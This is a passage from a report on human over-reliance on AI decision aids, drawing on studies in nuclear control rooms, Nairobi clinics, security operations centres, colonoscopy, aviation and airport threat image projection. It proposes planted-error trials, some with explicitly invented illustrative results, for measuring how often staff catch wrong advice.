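Operators may also check less when errors become rarer. Suppose an assistant gives one wrong answer in every 100, and its operators check every answer and catch nine in ten of the errors. They then miss one error per 1,000 answers. If grounding reduces the assistant's error rate to one in 1,000, the operators may sensibly decide that checking is no longer worth the time, and they will still miss one error per 1,000 answers. The plant saves the time spent on checks but is no safer, and its operators may be out of practice when an error does occur.

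Researchers could find out whether grounding makes errors easier to catch by adapting the simulator test in which a valve position appears beside a wrong diagnosis. They would replace the valve position with PRO-AID's equations and live readings. Counting the assistant's errors would show only whether grounding makes them less frequent.

### Reviewing documents over months

Much of the work in nuclear safety involves documents. In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues studied how far LLMs can automate interpreting a plant's technical specifications and related documents, which typically run to thousands of pages. Regulators and safety analysts could similarly use LLMs to summarise a company's submission or check it against the rules.

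Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that slow work leads to over-reliance in its own way, even though a reviewer with months to spend can verify almost anything. Reviewers get used to a tool that is nearly always right, and after a year or two, when it flags no problems in a submission, they may take that as evidence that there are none. A tool that was often wrong would be less dangerous in this respect because the institution would stop using it.

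Stein's second concern is that the tool's framing narrows what reviewers look for, much as an AI-drafted list of hazards can distract a safety analyst from hazards missing from it. Even with months to investigate an LLM's five questions about a plant's emergency generators, a reviewer might never ask whether one flood could disable them all.

The third concern is that responsibility spreads across the team until nobody checks. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of catching an error, all three will miss it one time in eight. If each relaxes because the others are also checking, and each one's chance falls to 20%, all three will miss it about half the time, about as often as a single reviewer who did not relax.

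Stein presents these as risks to prepare for, because regulators have not yet used AI in this way on a large scale. The evidence comes mainly from faster-paced work in aviation and medicine, including the experiment in which pairs of students missed as many unannounced events as individuals. The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how a reviewer's checking changes over two years of using an LLM.

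Stein recommends that a qualified person assess the most important safety questions before seeing the AI's answer, that named individuals take responsibility for each judgement, and that staff do some reviews without AI to keep up their skills. Naming responsible individuals may help less than expected, since making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors in the 1998 experiment.

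Stein also recommends tracking how often reviewers change the AI's findings and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch in blind tests, which would supply the missing evidence. The first measure is ambiguous because reviewers should also make fewer changes if the tool improves. Planted errors avoid this ambiguity. An organiser could alter an AI summary so that it gives a pump's test interval as 24 months when the submission gives 18, or delete a requirement that the company has not met. The organiser would record every change and undo it before anyone made a licensing decision.

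Collecting enough planted errors is difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share that reviewers catch, a regulator would need about 80 planted errors before the fall and another 80 after it. An office that completes a few large reviews a year would have to plant several errors in each or use short practice documents.

In a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that using LLMs to draft licensing documents faster misses the purpose of licensing, which is for people to reason about a plant's safety and understand it. On this view, even an error-free draft could do harm, because engineers who did not work through the argument would be less able to recognise when it stopped being true. Researchers could test part of this claim by planting errors in later revisions of a safety argument and checking whether engineers who wrote the original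 themselves catch more of them than engineers who edited an LLM's draft.

### What nuclear validation already tests

Nuclear regulators could add tests of over-reliance to an existing review process. NUREG-0711 is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to reviewing how a plant's designers have accounted for the people who will run it. According to Stein, it calls for designers to justify what they automate, evaluate the monitoring this leaves to operators, and show that operators can take manual control when automation fails.

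The process includes validating the complete control room. Crews work through normal operations, equipment failures and accidents in a realistic simulator. Evaluators record what happens to the simulated plant and assess the crew's performance, workload and awareness of the situation.

A control room could pass a test of failed automation and still be vulnerable to wrong advice from an assistant. If the assistant's screen goes blank, the crew knows that it has to manage without it. But the crew gets no warning when the assistant confidently identifies the wrong component as the cause of a problem, and has to discover the error itself.

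Evaluators could add planted errors to validation with few changes, because they already know the correct response to each simulated event. They could run some events with right advice, some with wrong advice and some with no assistance. They would also need to set the pass criterion in advance. A reasonable standard might allow a crew to accept a wrong diagnosis briefly, as long as it recognised the mistake before the plant left its safe limits.

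Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, propose a framework for deciding how to evaluate LLMs in nuclear applications. For an assistant that advises crews during abnormal events, evaluating the LLM alone would not show how crews respond to its mistakes. Stein notes that existing guidance covers regulated companies' systems but not the regulator's own use of AI.

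### A simulator trial for control-room crews

The following trial would measure how often licensed crews follow an LLM's wrong advice. It would need 24 crews of three operators, probably from four or five plants. Each crew would handle the same 12 simulated events over two days, with correct advice in eight, wrong advice in two and no assistant in two. The researchers would rotate these conditions across crews so that, for every event, 16 crews receive correct advice, four receive wrong advice and four have no assistant.

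Some of the events should come in pairs that begin with the same alarm but have different causes. Otherwise, crews might learn that a certain kind of advice is always wrong.

| What happens | Right advice | Wrong advice | Evidence within the crew's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooling-water level reading falls because of a small leak | Isolate the leak | Treat the sensor as faulty and continue | A second level sensor is also falling, and water is collecting in the drain |
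| The same reading falls because its sensor has failed | Switch to the second sensor | Isolate a leak | The second sensor is steady, and the drain is dry |
| Flow to a heat exchanger drops because a valve has drifted shut | Reopen the valve | Switch to the standby strainer | The valve's position indicator |
| A pump fails while a tank elsewhere slowly overfills | Deal with both problems | Deal with the pump, with no mention of the tank | The trend of the tank's level |

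The last event tests for omission errors, because everything the assistant writes about the pump is true. The researchers should base the wrong advice on mistakes that current LLMs actually make. Operators outside the study should confirm that a crew could reject that advice in the time available.

Most of the pilots at Telluride never consulted their assistant, so in this trial the first answer would appear automatically with the alarm, in identical words for every crew that received that version. An LLM would answer any further questions, with instructions to defend the diagnosis but never to invent a plant reading. How often crews choose to consult an assistant also matters, but measuring it requires a separate set of events.

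Crews should start with at least four events without wrong advice, because their first experiences with the tool in practice would probably be good. The remaining events should come in random order. The first wrong answer each crew receives should be analysed separately, because a crew that catches one error may check everything afterwards. The results should not affect anybody's licence, and crews should not discuss the events until everyone has finished.

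For each event, the researchers would record the crew's first diagnosis, the displays it opened before acting, its first important action and whether the plant stayed within safe limits. They would also record who questioned the advice and whether that person looked at an instrument or only reread it. These invented results show how the main comparison would work.

| First important action | No assistant (48 events) | Wrong advice (48 events) | Right advice (192 events) |
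|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 (79%) | 24 (50%) | 173 (90%) |
| The one the wrong advice recommends | 4 (8%) | 20 (42%) | 5 (3%) |
| Anything else | 6 (13%) | 4 (8%) | 14 (7%) |

Wrong advice lowered the share of correct actions by 29 percentage points (with a margin of error of about 18 points), while right advice raised it by 11 points. At these rates, the assistant would improve the crews' average performance if it were right more than about 73% of the time, so plant managers who looked only at averages could judge it a success.

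Of the 20 crews that took the wrong action, about 16 probably did so because of the advice, since crews without an assistant took the same action in four of 48 events.

Designers could use the logs to decide what to change. For example, if 17 of the 20 crews never opened the display that could have exposed the error, the designers could put that display beside the assistant's answer.

A single plant with six crews could run the same events, but the margin of error would be about 36 points, too wide to detect the effect in this example. The test assistant's two wrong answers in every ten would also be far more than a plant should accept from a real assistant.

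A second trial could test the crew check by hiding the assistant's answer from the supervisor in half the crews. Supervisors who had not seen the answer might be more likely to look at the instruments themselves. If this reduced the share of crews following wrong advice from 50% to 30%, a trial would need about 90 crews to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Several companies would have to run the same events and pool their results.

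## Reliance in the daily work of clinicians and security analysts

Testing operators with deliberately wrong advice in a simulator takes time and money, and tests of control-room crews also need several companies to cooperate. Employers that already use decision aids can collect evidence about reliance more easily, because their software records every day what the aid advised and what staff did next. These records come from real work, but they seldom show whether the advice was right.

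### An assistant that flags mistakes in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a one-year internship. In 2025 Penda gave some of them AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the medical record during a visit. Whenever they finish a part of the record, such as the patient's history or the diagnosis, the model automatically checks for mistakes and returns a colour.

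- Green means that it found no concerns.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose whether to read.
- Red means a serious concern. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can then leave the decision as it was.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda assigned the clinicians at random within each clinic. The model also reviewed the comparison group's records in "shadow mode", with its alerts hidden, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

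Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from then looked for errors in a random sample of the records. The results cover the last seven weeks, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 32% | 22–41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1–19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% |
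| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% |

The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, but the random assignment and blind reviews make this fairly strong evidence that the tool helped. But the physicians judged only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. A week later, similar shares of patients in the two groups reported that they did not feel better (3.8% with AI Consult and 4.3% without, not a significant difference).

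### Serious alerts left unresolved

Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last review of at least one part of the record was still red. At the start of the study the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts resolved hardly more of the problems than those who did not.

Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, arranged for respected colleagues to coach other clinicians, and told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from a non-significant 4% in the first month to 13%.

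A high rate can mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and disagreed. Only some of this is under-reliance, because some alerts are wrong. The reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits in which the diagnosis was left in red, compared with 35% for yellow and 21% for green. The colours are therefore informative, but the reviewers found no significant diagnostic error in more than half of the visits left in red, so clinicians may have been right not to act on many of those alerts.

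| | Clinician changes the decision | Clinician leaves the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Alert is right | Corrects a mistake | Under-relies |
| Alert is wrong | Abandons a sound decision | Rightly overrides the alert |

The log shows whether a clinician followed the tool's advice but not whether the advice was right, which the researchers knew in advance in the diagnosis trials with planted errors. At Penda, a clinician who abandoned a sound decision to clear a red alert would have improved the left-in-red rate. One clinician complained that the tool gave a red alert for injections "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything". Switching that patient to tablets to clear the alert would have been logged as a success.

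Clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16 minutes on each visit, compared with 13 minutes for those without it, and the gap was wider in visits that the model reviewed more times. They seem to have done more than dismiss the alerts, but the extra time doesn't show whether they checked the advice or simply followed it.

### Looking for harm in the records

To find harmful acceptance, an independent reviewer has to see the record as it stood before the alert, the alert itself and the final record. Penda's quality team did this for 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no harmful advice in the 99 cases they could score. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If the tool gave one answer at each of Penda's 400,000 annual visits, a 3% rate would mean 12,000 harmful answers a year.

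Penda also reviewed 12 safety reports that staff filed during the study, seven of them from the group with AI Consult. The tool's advice had not created a new risk in any of them. In three of the seven, including one about an infant's death, the tool had raised a concern that might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen or followed it. But staff report only the problems they notice. The physicians found diagnostic errors in about a third of the visits they reviewed, so the 12 reports can have captured only a small fraction of the problems.

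In three other reports, AI Consult did not point out a safer choice, for instance when a clinician prescribed a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The clinicians may have taken the lack of a warning as approval, which would make these omission errors, or they might have made the same mistakes without the tool.

To test whether a green mark makes clinicians less careful, researchers could take visits in which the model's first review was green and compare the errors of clinicians who saw the mark with those of clinicians in shadow mode, where the software hid it. More errors among those who saw the mark would suggest that it does. The comparison should use the early weeks of the study, because clinicians with the tool later began to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared, and the share of their visits in which the first review was red fell from 45% to 35%.

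Judging individual cases is harder than comparing averages. The study's agreement statistics imply that two physicians reviewing the same visit agreed about two-thirds of the time on whether it contained a diagnostic error. Chance alone would produce 56% agreement. Reviewers might agree more often if they saw the decisions made before and after an alert in random order and only had to choose the better one.

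### What security analysts ask

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Its analysts receive alerts and decide which to dismiss and which to investigate. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 over the ten months to March 2024. Three of the analysts were interns, and the rest had three to five years of experience.

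About 31% of the analysts' questions were about computer commands, often in the form "what does this do?" Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident report, and 11% were about code. Analysts requested a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of all the questions. They did so in 3% of the 950 questions about commands, and those requests came from just seven analysts.

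Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use the LLM to interpret evidence and make the decisions themselves. The analysts' questions fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because an interpretation may determine the decision. Suppose an analyst asks what a command does, and the LLM describes it as a routine update check when it actually downloads malware. The analyst then dismisses the alert. The log shows only a request for an explanation, yet the analyst has followed wrong advice. GPT-4's explanations of commands often inferred a command's purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour, so they could easily suggest a verdict that nobody had asked for.

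The analysts' habits may also reflect the rules they worked under. The company barred them from entering confidential information, and the model had no access to internal systems, so the model often lacked the evidence for a verdict. Analysts might ask for verdicts much more often if an assistant had direct access to the alerts. Still, other analysts express the same preference. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations. Most valued LLMs for tasks such as summarising reports but rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

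The logs have no data on the accuracy of the LLM's answers or of the analysts' decisions. They also contain more data from people who liked the tool. One analyst sent about 600 of the questions, while another stopped using it after two wrong answers in a row. The pilots at Telluride who gave up on their assistant would likewise have left almost no entries in such a log.

To measure over-reliance, the company could link each conversation to the alert that prompted it. A second analyst, who had not seen the conversation, would reinvestigate a sample of the dismissed alerts. When a dismissal turned out to be wrong, the researchers would check whether the LLM had made the same mistake. Comparing the error rates of analysts who asked the LLM and those who didn't would be misleading, because analysts probably ask about the harder alerts.

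Even linked logs would not record what analysts check outside the chat window. Observing analysts at work can capture some of those checks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) draws on fieldwork by researchers who worked as analysts in an operations centre and watched how their colleagues used an LLM assistant. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that took part in the eSentire study, plans to compare two years of logs with analysts' own accounts of their experience.

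### Security decisions with and without an LLM

Unlike the eSentire logs, a small experiment reported in *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) included questions with known answers and a group without an LLM. The researchers gave six security tasks to two focus groups of master's students with a background in the subject. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any LLM they liked.

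The LLM group did better on the easy and medium tasks. When students had to decide whether messages were attempts to steal information, the largest gap was on a legitimate one, which 88% of the LLM group and 18% of the unaided group recognised. (The paper also gives 64% as the lowest score of the unaided group, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

In the hardest tasks, students had to match defences to threats. Every student with an LLM matched "redundancy" (keeping spare systems and copies of data) to the same threat, and they also all agreed on "deception technology". The unaided students' answers varied much more. Agreement does no harm when the shared answer is right, but colleagues who all consult LLMs may be unable to catch each other's mistakes. On another hard question, several students in the LLM group chose the wrong defence.

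Pekaric and colleagues interpret mistakes like these as a sign of over-reliance. They may be right, but they did not plant any errors or collect the students' own answers before showing them the LLM's, so the students might have made the same mistakes without it. The groups were also small and not randomly assigned.

The researchers also report that LLMs helped psychologically resilient students most. Scores on a questionnaire about recovering from stress correlated with accuracy at 0.86 in the LLM group and 0.49 in the unaided group. With so few students, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time. The resilience scores in the LLM group also hardly varied, with a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale from 6 to 30. This evidence is too weak for an employer to use in choosing who gets an LLM.

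The experiment and the logs can't be combined to estimate a rate of over-reliance for working analysts, because the students answered direct questions about what was malicious and what to do, while the analysts mostly asked what a piece of evidence meant.

### Colonoscopy without the detector

A withdrawal test measures how well people perform without an aid after they have used it for a while. Researchers don't have to give them wrong advice, because the test measures the person alone. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used this approach with doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors' aid was an image detector that marks possible growths on the video, not an LLM.

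Four Polish centres introduced an AI detector for colonoscopies in late 2021. According to Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the detector with those in the three months after, when the same 19 experienced doctors were using it in other examinations.

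| Examinations without AI | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that over-reliance was part of the cause. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the detector's marks and searched the image less actively without them.

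But the study had no comparison group, so other changes between autumn and winter could have contributed to the drop in detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists longer-term trends, the season and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients differ in other ways too. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI could have shown whether detection also fell there that winter.

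A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using an AI detector. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the detector | After its removal |
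|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the detector. Their result after its removal is hard to interpret because by then they had gained many months of practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of up to about 5 points. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 7% of the time.

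The Norwegian data also suggest that a different mix of patients is unlikely to explain the whole Polish result. Doctors found growths in 56% of patients who came for a follow-up after earlier growths or cancer, and in 30% of those who came because of symptoms. At those rates, the share of follow-up patients would have to fall by more than 20 percentage points for the mix alone to lower detection by 6 points.

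Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors worked without the detector on some examinations while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Polish arrangement is more relevant to a plant operator whose assistant fails mid-shift, because she would have no time to readjust.

### Pilots without their automation

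Some kinds of skill may survive reliance on automation better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots had largely kept their hand-flying skills. When they flew an arrival without the autopilot or its on-screen guidance, they left the assigned course in only 1 of 48 cases. They had far more trouble navigating without the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and selects the next step. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. All but one pilot made at least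 one navigation error.

The researchers also disabled the system that announces instrument failures and made the pilot's altimeter lag. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters. Twelve strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not checked. Checking helped, but seven of the 11 pilots who checked still did not act in time.

The pilots had practised neither skill much. Only two ever turned off both the autopilot and its guidance to stay in practice, and none practised the older method of navigation. Lack of practice therefore seems to have harmed their reasoning more than their control of the aircraft. But Casner and colleagues had no measurements from earlier in the pilots' careers, so they could not show how much either skill had declined. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a test of 126 airline pilots, concludes, however, that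 automation erodes hand-flying skill.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with 16 pilots its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.83. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their reasoning skills if they follow what the automation is doing. Alternatively, pilots who find navigation difficult may be more easily distracted.

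An LLM that diagnoses faults takes over reasoning that operators would otherwise do, so these results are a reason to test operators without it. A plant could have its crews diagnose simulated faults unaided before it introduces an assistant and again six months later. A similar plant without an assistant would run the same tests for comparison. If correct diagnoses fell from 80% to 70% at the first plant and from 80% to 77% at the second, the assistant would probably account for about seven of the ten points. Such a fall would mean that crews are less able to recognise wrong advice from the assistant, though it would not prove that they follow it.

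### How monitoring changes the record

People may work differently when they know their work is being measured. After Penda began sharing individual left-in-red rates, the 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates left no alerts in red. Unless every alert was right, these clinicians must sometimes have followed a wrong alert or reworded their notes until it disappeared.

The ratings weakly support the second possibility. Physicians who reviewed the records found 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer when it did the reviewing. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians who work with one LLM may learn to write notes that another LLM rates highly.

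The eSentire analysts had less reason to worry about their managers, because they had volunteered and the company anonymised their questions. But anonymous records can't show whether junior analysts rely on the LLM more than senior ones. Independent researchers could hold the individual records and give managers only the totals. They could also plant test cases with known answers in live work, though staff may resent those too.

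| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses | How staff may react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of accepted and ignored alerts | How often people change a decision after an alert | Whether the alert was right, and why people ignored it | Clear alerts to improve their score |
| Conversation log | What people ask, and who stops asking | What they decided, and what they checked elsewhere | Avoid questions that might look ignorant, or use a private chatbot |
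| Independent review of case records | Whether a changed decision was better or worse | Facts that nobody wrote down | Write notes to satisfy the reviewer |
| Safety reports from staff | Serious harm, and advice that could have prevented it | Mistakes that nobody noticed | Leave out their own mistakes |
| Withdrawal test | Whether unaided performance has changed | Whether people follow wrong advice while they have the aid | Practise beforehand, or try harder than usual |

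## Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

Airport security managers can learn even less from records of everyday work than clinics and security companies can, because real bombs and guns are so rare that the records contain almost no evidence of whether a screener would notice one. Managers therefore insert images of weapons and explosives into the X-rays of real bags, so they know when there was something to find.

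### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection plants threats in X-ray images during normal screening. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

1. Software picks an image of a threat from a library and merges it with the X-ray of a passenger's bag. It usually does this for 1–4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
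3. The software immediately reveals whether it inserted the threat. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the image, because the bag could still contain something dangerous. If it did not, staff inspect the bag.
4. The software records a hit or a miss under the screener's login.

A screener who does not react in time sees a message about the missed image, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

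The idea of planting threats is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed similar suggestions for industrial inspectors and people monitoring radar in 1964. When American airports were about to adopt it, officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

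The scores can affect a screener's job. Managers at American airports have to review them every month and send anyone below a target percentage for retraining, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. At many airports under European Union rules, a screener with too low a score must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

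### What the scores measure

Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. Some images are much harder than others, so one screener may get a run of obvious guns and another a run of well-hidden explosives. The researchers therefore calculated how many images a screener must see for their score to be reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners instead of luck.

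| Reliability | Images needed per screener, first six months | Images needed per screener, last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. Screeners saw an average of 345 planted images every six months, or about 58 a month. By the study's average figures, a score based on 58 images would have a reliability of about 0.52, so nearly half of the variation in scores would be due to luck. If American screeners see similar numbers of images, a monthly score is a poor basis for deciding who needs retraining.

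The estimate of 14 planted errors from Skitka's student experiment looks optimistic for professionals, because the students differed widely from one another, while most of the certified screeners found most of the images.

Scoring a screener took more images by the end of the study because the average hit rate had risen to around 90%, which left less room for screeners to differ. They may have become better at their job or learned to recognise the images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

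Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores predict the detection of real objects by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation above average had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the planted images, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

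One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. About a third showed either a visible flaw, such as a threat that seemed to pass through another object, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65% of the images on loose items in a tray and 8% of those on bags. Screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons, which would raise their scores without improving security.

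Covert tests avoid artificial images, but staff may find out about them. In 2015 the US Transportation Security Administration hired a contractor to repeat its covert tests at 40 airports. GAO reports that screeners did worse than in the tests local staff had run. Many local managers had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise.

### Why people miss rare threats

Planting images also makes threats less rare, which matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

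Professionals also miss more threats when threats are rare. In a later experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, newly trained airport screeners looked for weapons in five sets of X-rays, and threats were rare in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners were better at finding threats in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

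*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became much stricter, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

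People also seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears. In a study of simulated baggage screening, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Planted cases can help people find rare targets, but planting one kind of error may do little to help them notice another. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more of the Ts in these ordinary displays when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a T for every 250 ordinary ones. In a second experiment, students searched for both T and O, and detection of each letter improved in proportion to how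 often it appeared in the extra displays.

### Trials in which errors are common

Because of the low-prevalence effect, trials of LLM advice could overestimate how often people catch mistakes if mistakes are rarer in real use. Half the recommendations were wrong in the error group of Qazi's trial, and two in ten would be wrong in the control-room trial proposed earlier.

Suppose operators catch 80% of wrong answers when half the answers are wrong. Suppose that when only one answer in 100 is wrong, they are just as able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but demand more evidence before calling an answer wrong, to the same extent as in the 2005 experiment. They would then catch only about 46% of the errors.

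That figure is only an illustration, because judging an argument is different from searching a picture. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion shifted by about one standard deviation more when they were told after each decision whether they were right. Operators seldom get such feedback, so the effect might be weaker for them. But a good assistant may err much less than once in 100 answers, and the effect grows as targets become rarer. A trial's best evidence about rare errors is probably how people respond to the first wrong answer after a run of right ones.

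### How long it takes to observe rare errors

Studying errors at their natural frequency takes a long time. If an assistant errs once in 200 answers, researchers must follow about 10,000 decisions to observe 50 errors. An operator who asks 20 questions a day would need 500 working days to make that many decisions. Checking all 10,000 answers to find the wrong ones would take more than 800 hours at five minutes each.

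Even 50 errors give only a rough estimate of the share that operators catch. If they catch 40, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 67% to 89%. If they catch all 50, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Researchers who plant errors don't have to wait as long for errors to occur, and they already know which answers they altered. But planting also makes errors more common. The table assumes the assistant still makes its own mistakes in one of every 200 unaltered answers.

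| Answers with a planted error | Decisions needed for 50 planted errors | Errors of both kinds per 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 (for 50 natural errors) | 1 |
| 1 in 200 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 50 | 2,500 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 21 |
| 1 in 2 | 100 | 101 |

Planting an error in one answer in 50 cuts the wait by three-quarters, but operators then see five times as many errors. This could make them more suspicious, so they might catch a larger share of errors than they would without planting. Researchers could estimate this effect by planting errors at different rates for different teams. If teams catch 70% of planted errors when one answer in 20 contains one, and 55% when one in 100 does, they would probably catch less than 55% of errors with no planting.

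Airports avoid part of this problem because they plant images continuously, so they score screeners under the same conditions in which screeners will continue to work. A hospital that planted errors for three months and then stopped would learn less about how its staff behave afterwards.

A permanent programme also collects enough data to show when people miss things. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' detection of planted images began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. An employer could check whether staff catch fewer of an LLM's errors late in a shift. But the records have to be complete. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports submitted no planted-image results in 2013, partly because some X-ray machines could not upload them automatically.

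### Safer ways to plant wrong advice

A screener who misses a planted gun does no harm, because the gun is not in the bag, but an operator who misses a planted error in an LLM's answer might close the wrong valve. Employers therefore need a way to show staff wrong advice without affecting the real operation.

| Method | What staff do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow system | Off-duty staff receive live data and altered advice on a copy of the system that controls nothing | Events are real and unfold at their real speed | Staff know that their decisions have no effect |
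| Replayed events | Staff work through past cases with altered advice | Researchers can establish the right answer beforehand | Staff may remember the case, and a recording cannot respond to their actions |
| Withdrawn error | Staff see wrong advice during real work, and software replaces it if they accept it | Staff do not know which answers are tests | The error could cause harm if the software fails to withdraw it |

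Replaying past events is a good way to test security analysts. A manager could return a closed alert to the queue with an LLM summary that wrongly describes malware as a routine update. If the analyst dismissed it, no attacker would benefit, because a colleague would already have dealt with the original alert. This method would work poorly for a reactor operator, because the reactor's temperature depends on what she does. A plant could use a shadow system to test her diagnosis, but it would need a simulator to show the results of her actions.

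The closest equivalent to a planted X-ray image is a planted error that the software withdraws before anyone acts on it. If a clinician accepts a wrong dose planted by researchers, the software reveals the test and shows the correct dose before the prescription is sent. This works only if the software controls the step between accepting the advice and acting on it. It can't withdraw advice that an operator has already passed to a colleague by radio. The correction also has to be clear, because the clinician might remember the wrong dose and use it for a later patient.

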